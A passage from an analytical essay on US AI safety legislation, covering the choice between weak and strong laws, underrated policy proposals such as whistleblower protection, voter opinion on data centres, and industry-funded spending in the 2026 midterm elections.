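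This is more than 3 if q is above 0.125, so the weak law is worth passing unless it cuts the strong law's chances from 30% to below 12.5%. Ordinary fatigue with regulation might not lower them that far, but a federal ceiling could, because it would stop states from taking the next step as California, New York and Illinois did. Advocates should therefore worry more about whether a bill prevents stronger laws than about whether it is weak.

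The calculation leaves out time. If superintelligence is two years away, a sequence of laws that takes ten years to become strong is not much use. A modest request can also mislead, because a lawmaker who is told that AI could kill everyone and is then asked for quarterly reports may reasonably conclude that the speaker does not mean the warning.

Large demands could also backfire by making the whole cause look extreme, though Dickens doubts this. His earlier research found that peaceful protests increased public support, though violent ones may reduce it. He thinks the real mistake was telling people how powerful AI would be, because this encouraged some of them to build it.

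Opinion within the field has moved a long way. A few years ago, AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* complained that even people worried about AI, some of whom feared losing an arms race, had little interest in slowing it down. By September 2026, the head of Anthropic was publicly arguing for a slower pace.

### Proposals with few champions

Dickens thinks the field spends too much on research and too little on getting laws passed. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. He particularly wants more people to draft legislation and explain the danger to policymakers. Among the policy ideas he would like to see get more attention are:

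- rules on which warning signs should trigger a pause, and what it would take to enforce one
- a ban on recursive self-improvement
- a legal duty for companies to keep the promises in their own safety policies

Congress has moved partway on the last two measures. Trahan's revised bill would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement but would not ban it. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers follow their published frameworks but let them change those frameworks without advance notice, so it might not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February 2026. Congress could fix this by requiring companies to give notice before they weaken a promise.

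Oddly, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act left whistleblower protection out of the July bill after including it in the June draft. At least 66% of the experts whom Uuk and colleagues surveyed thought this protection would reduce each of the four risks, and 99% thought it was technically feasible. It also costs the government little and needs no new auditors.

Two of the cheaper ideas also lack a prominent sponsor. Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours for researchers, who can lose their accounts or face lawsuits if they test a model in ways its terms of use forbid. Muehlhauser suggests an antitrust exemption, which has become more relevant since Amodei proposed that companies coordinate their pace. A narrow exemption would let companies share safety findings without legal risk, but a badly written one could help them fix prices or shut out competitors.

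### Voters

In NBC's 2026 midterm exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In the same poll, 23% called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Voters also approved nearly all of about 40 local measures to restrict data centres.

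Those results support frontier safety laws less strongly than they seem to. Voters ranked the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy as greater concerns. People also oppose data centres for many reasons. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed building data centres in their communities. The most common reason opponents gave was the environment.

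| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| General distrust of AI and the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

A politician could satisfy most of these voters by restricting construction or protecting them from higher electricity bills, without requiring any audits. Local bans might slow AI development a little, but analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* think projects may move to other states.

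In the August survey, 52% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats opposed local data centres. This matters for any bill that needs Republican votes in the Senate, because Republican members who vote for AI rules may have less to fear from their own voters than from Trump.

### Election spending

Two political networks funded by people in the AI industry, Public First and Leading the Future, took opposite sides in the election. Public First backs stricter regulation, while Leading the Future wants lighter federal rules. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded Public First.

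| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Main named donors | Anthropic | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman |
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's main arm. So a developer that the proposed rules would cover paid for much of the campaign supporting them. This is a reason to check whether the rules would burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, though it does not make the rules bad.

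Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory was in a New York primary in June, where it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's frontier AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But the victory also mobilised safety advocates, and OpenAI's president, Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation after protests from the company's employees.

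Both networks then put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Some of Leading the Future's candidates have also disappointed it. Byron Donalds, whom it supported with over $2 million in advertising, came out in favour of state AI rules before winning the governorship of Florida.

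Public First helped elect Wiener to the House, along with Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's original AI Act. They know how to draft AI laws and get them through a legislature, the skill Dickens thinks the field lacks. But they will be two members of a large majority, and new members rarely control what reaches a vote.

Money probably helps more to block a bill than to pass one, because opponents need to win only once, in the House, in the Senate or with the president. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.
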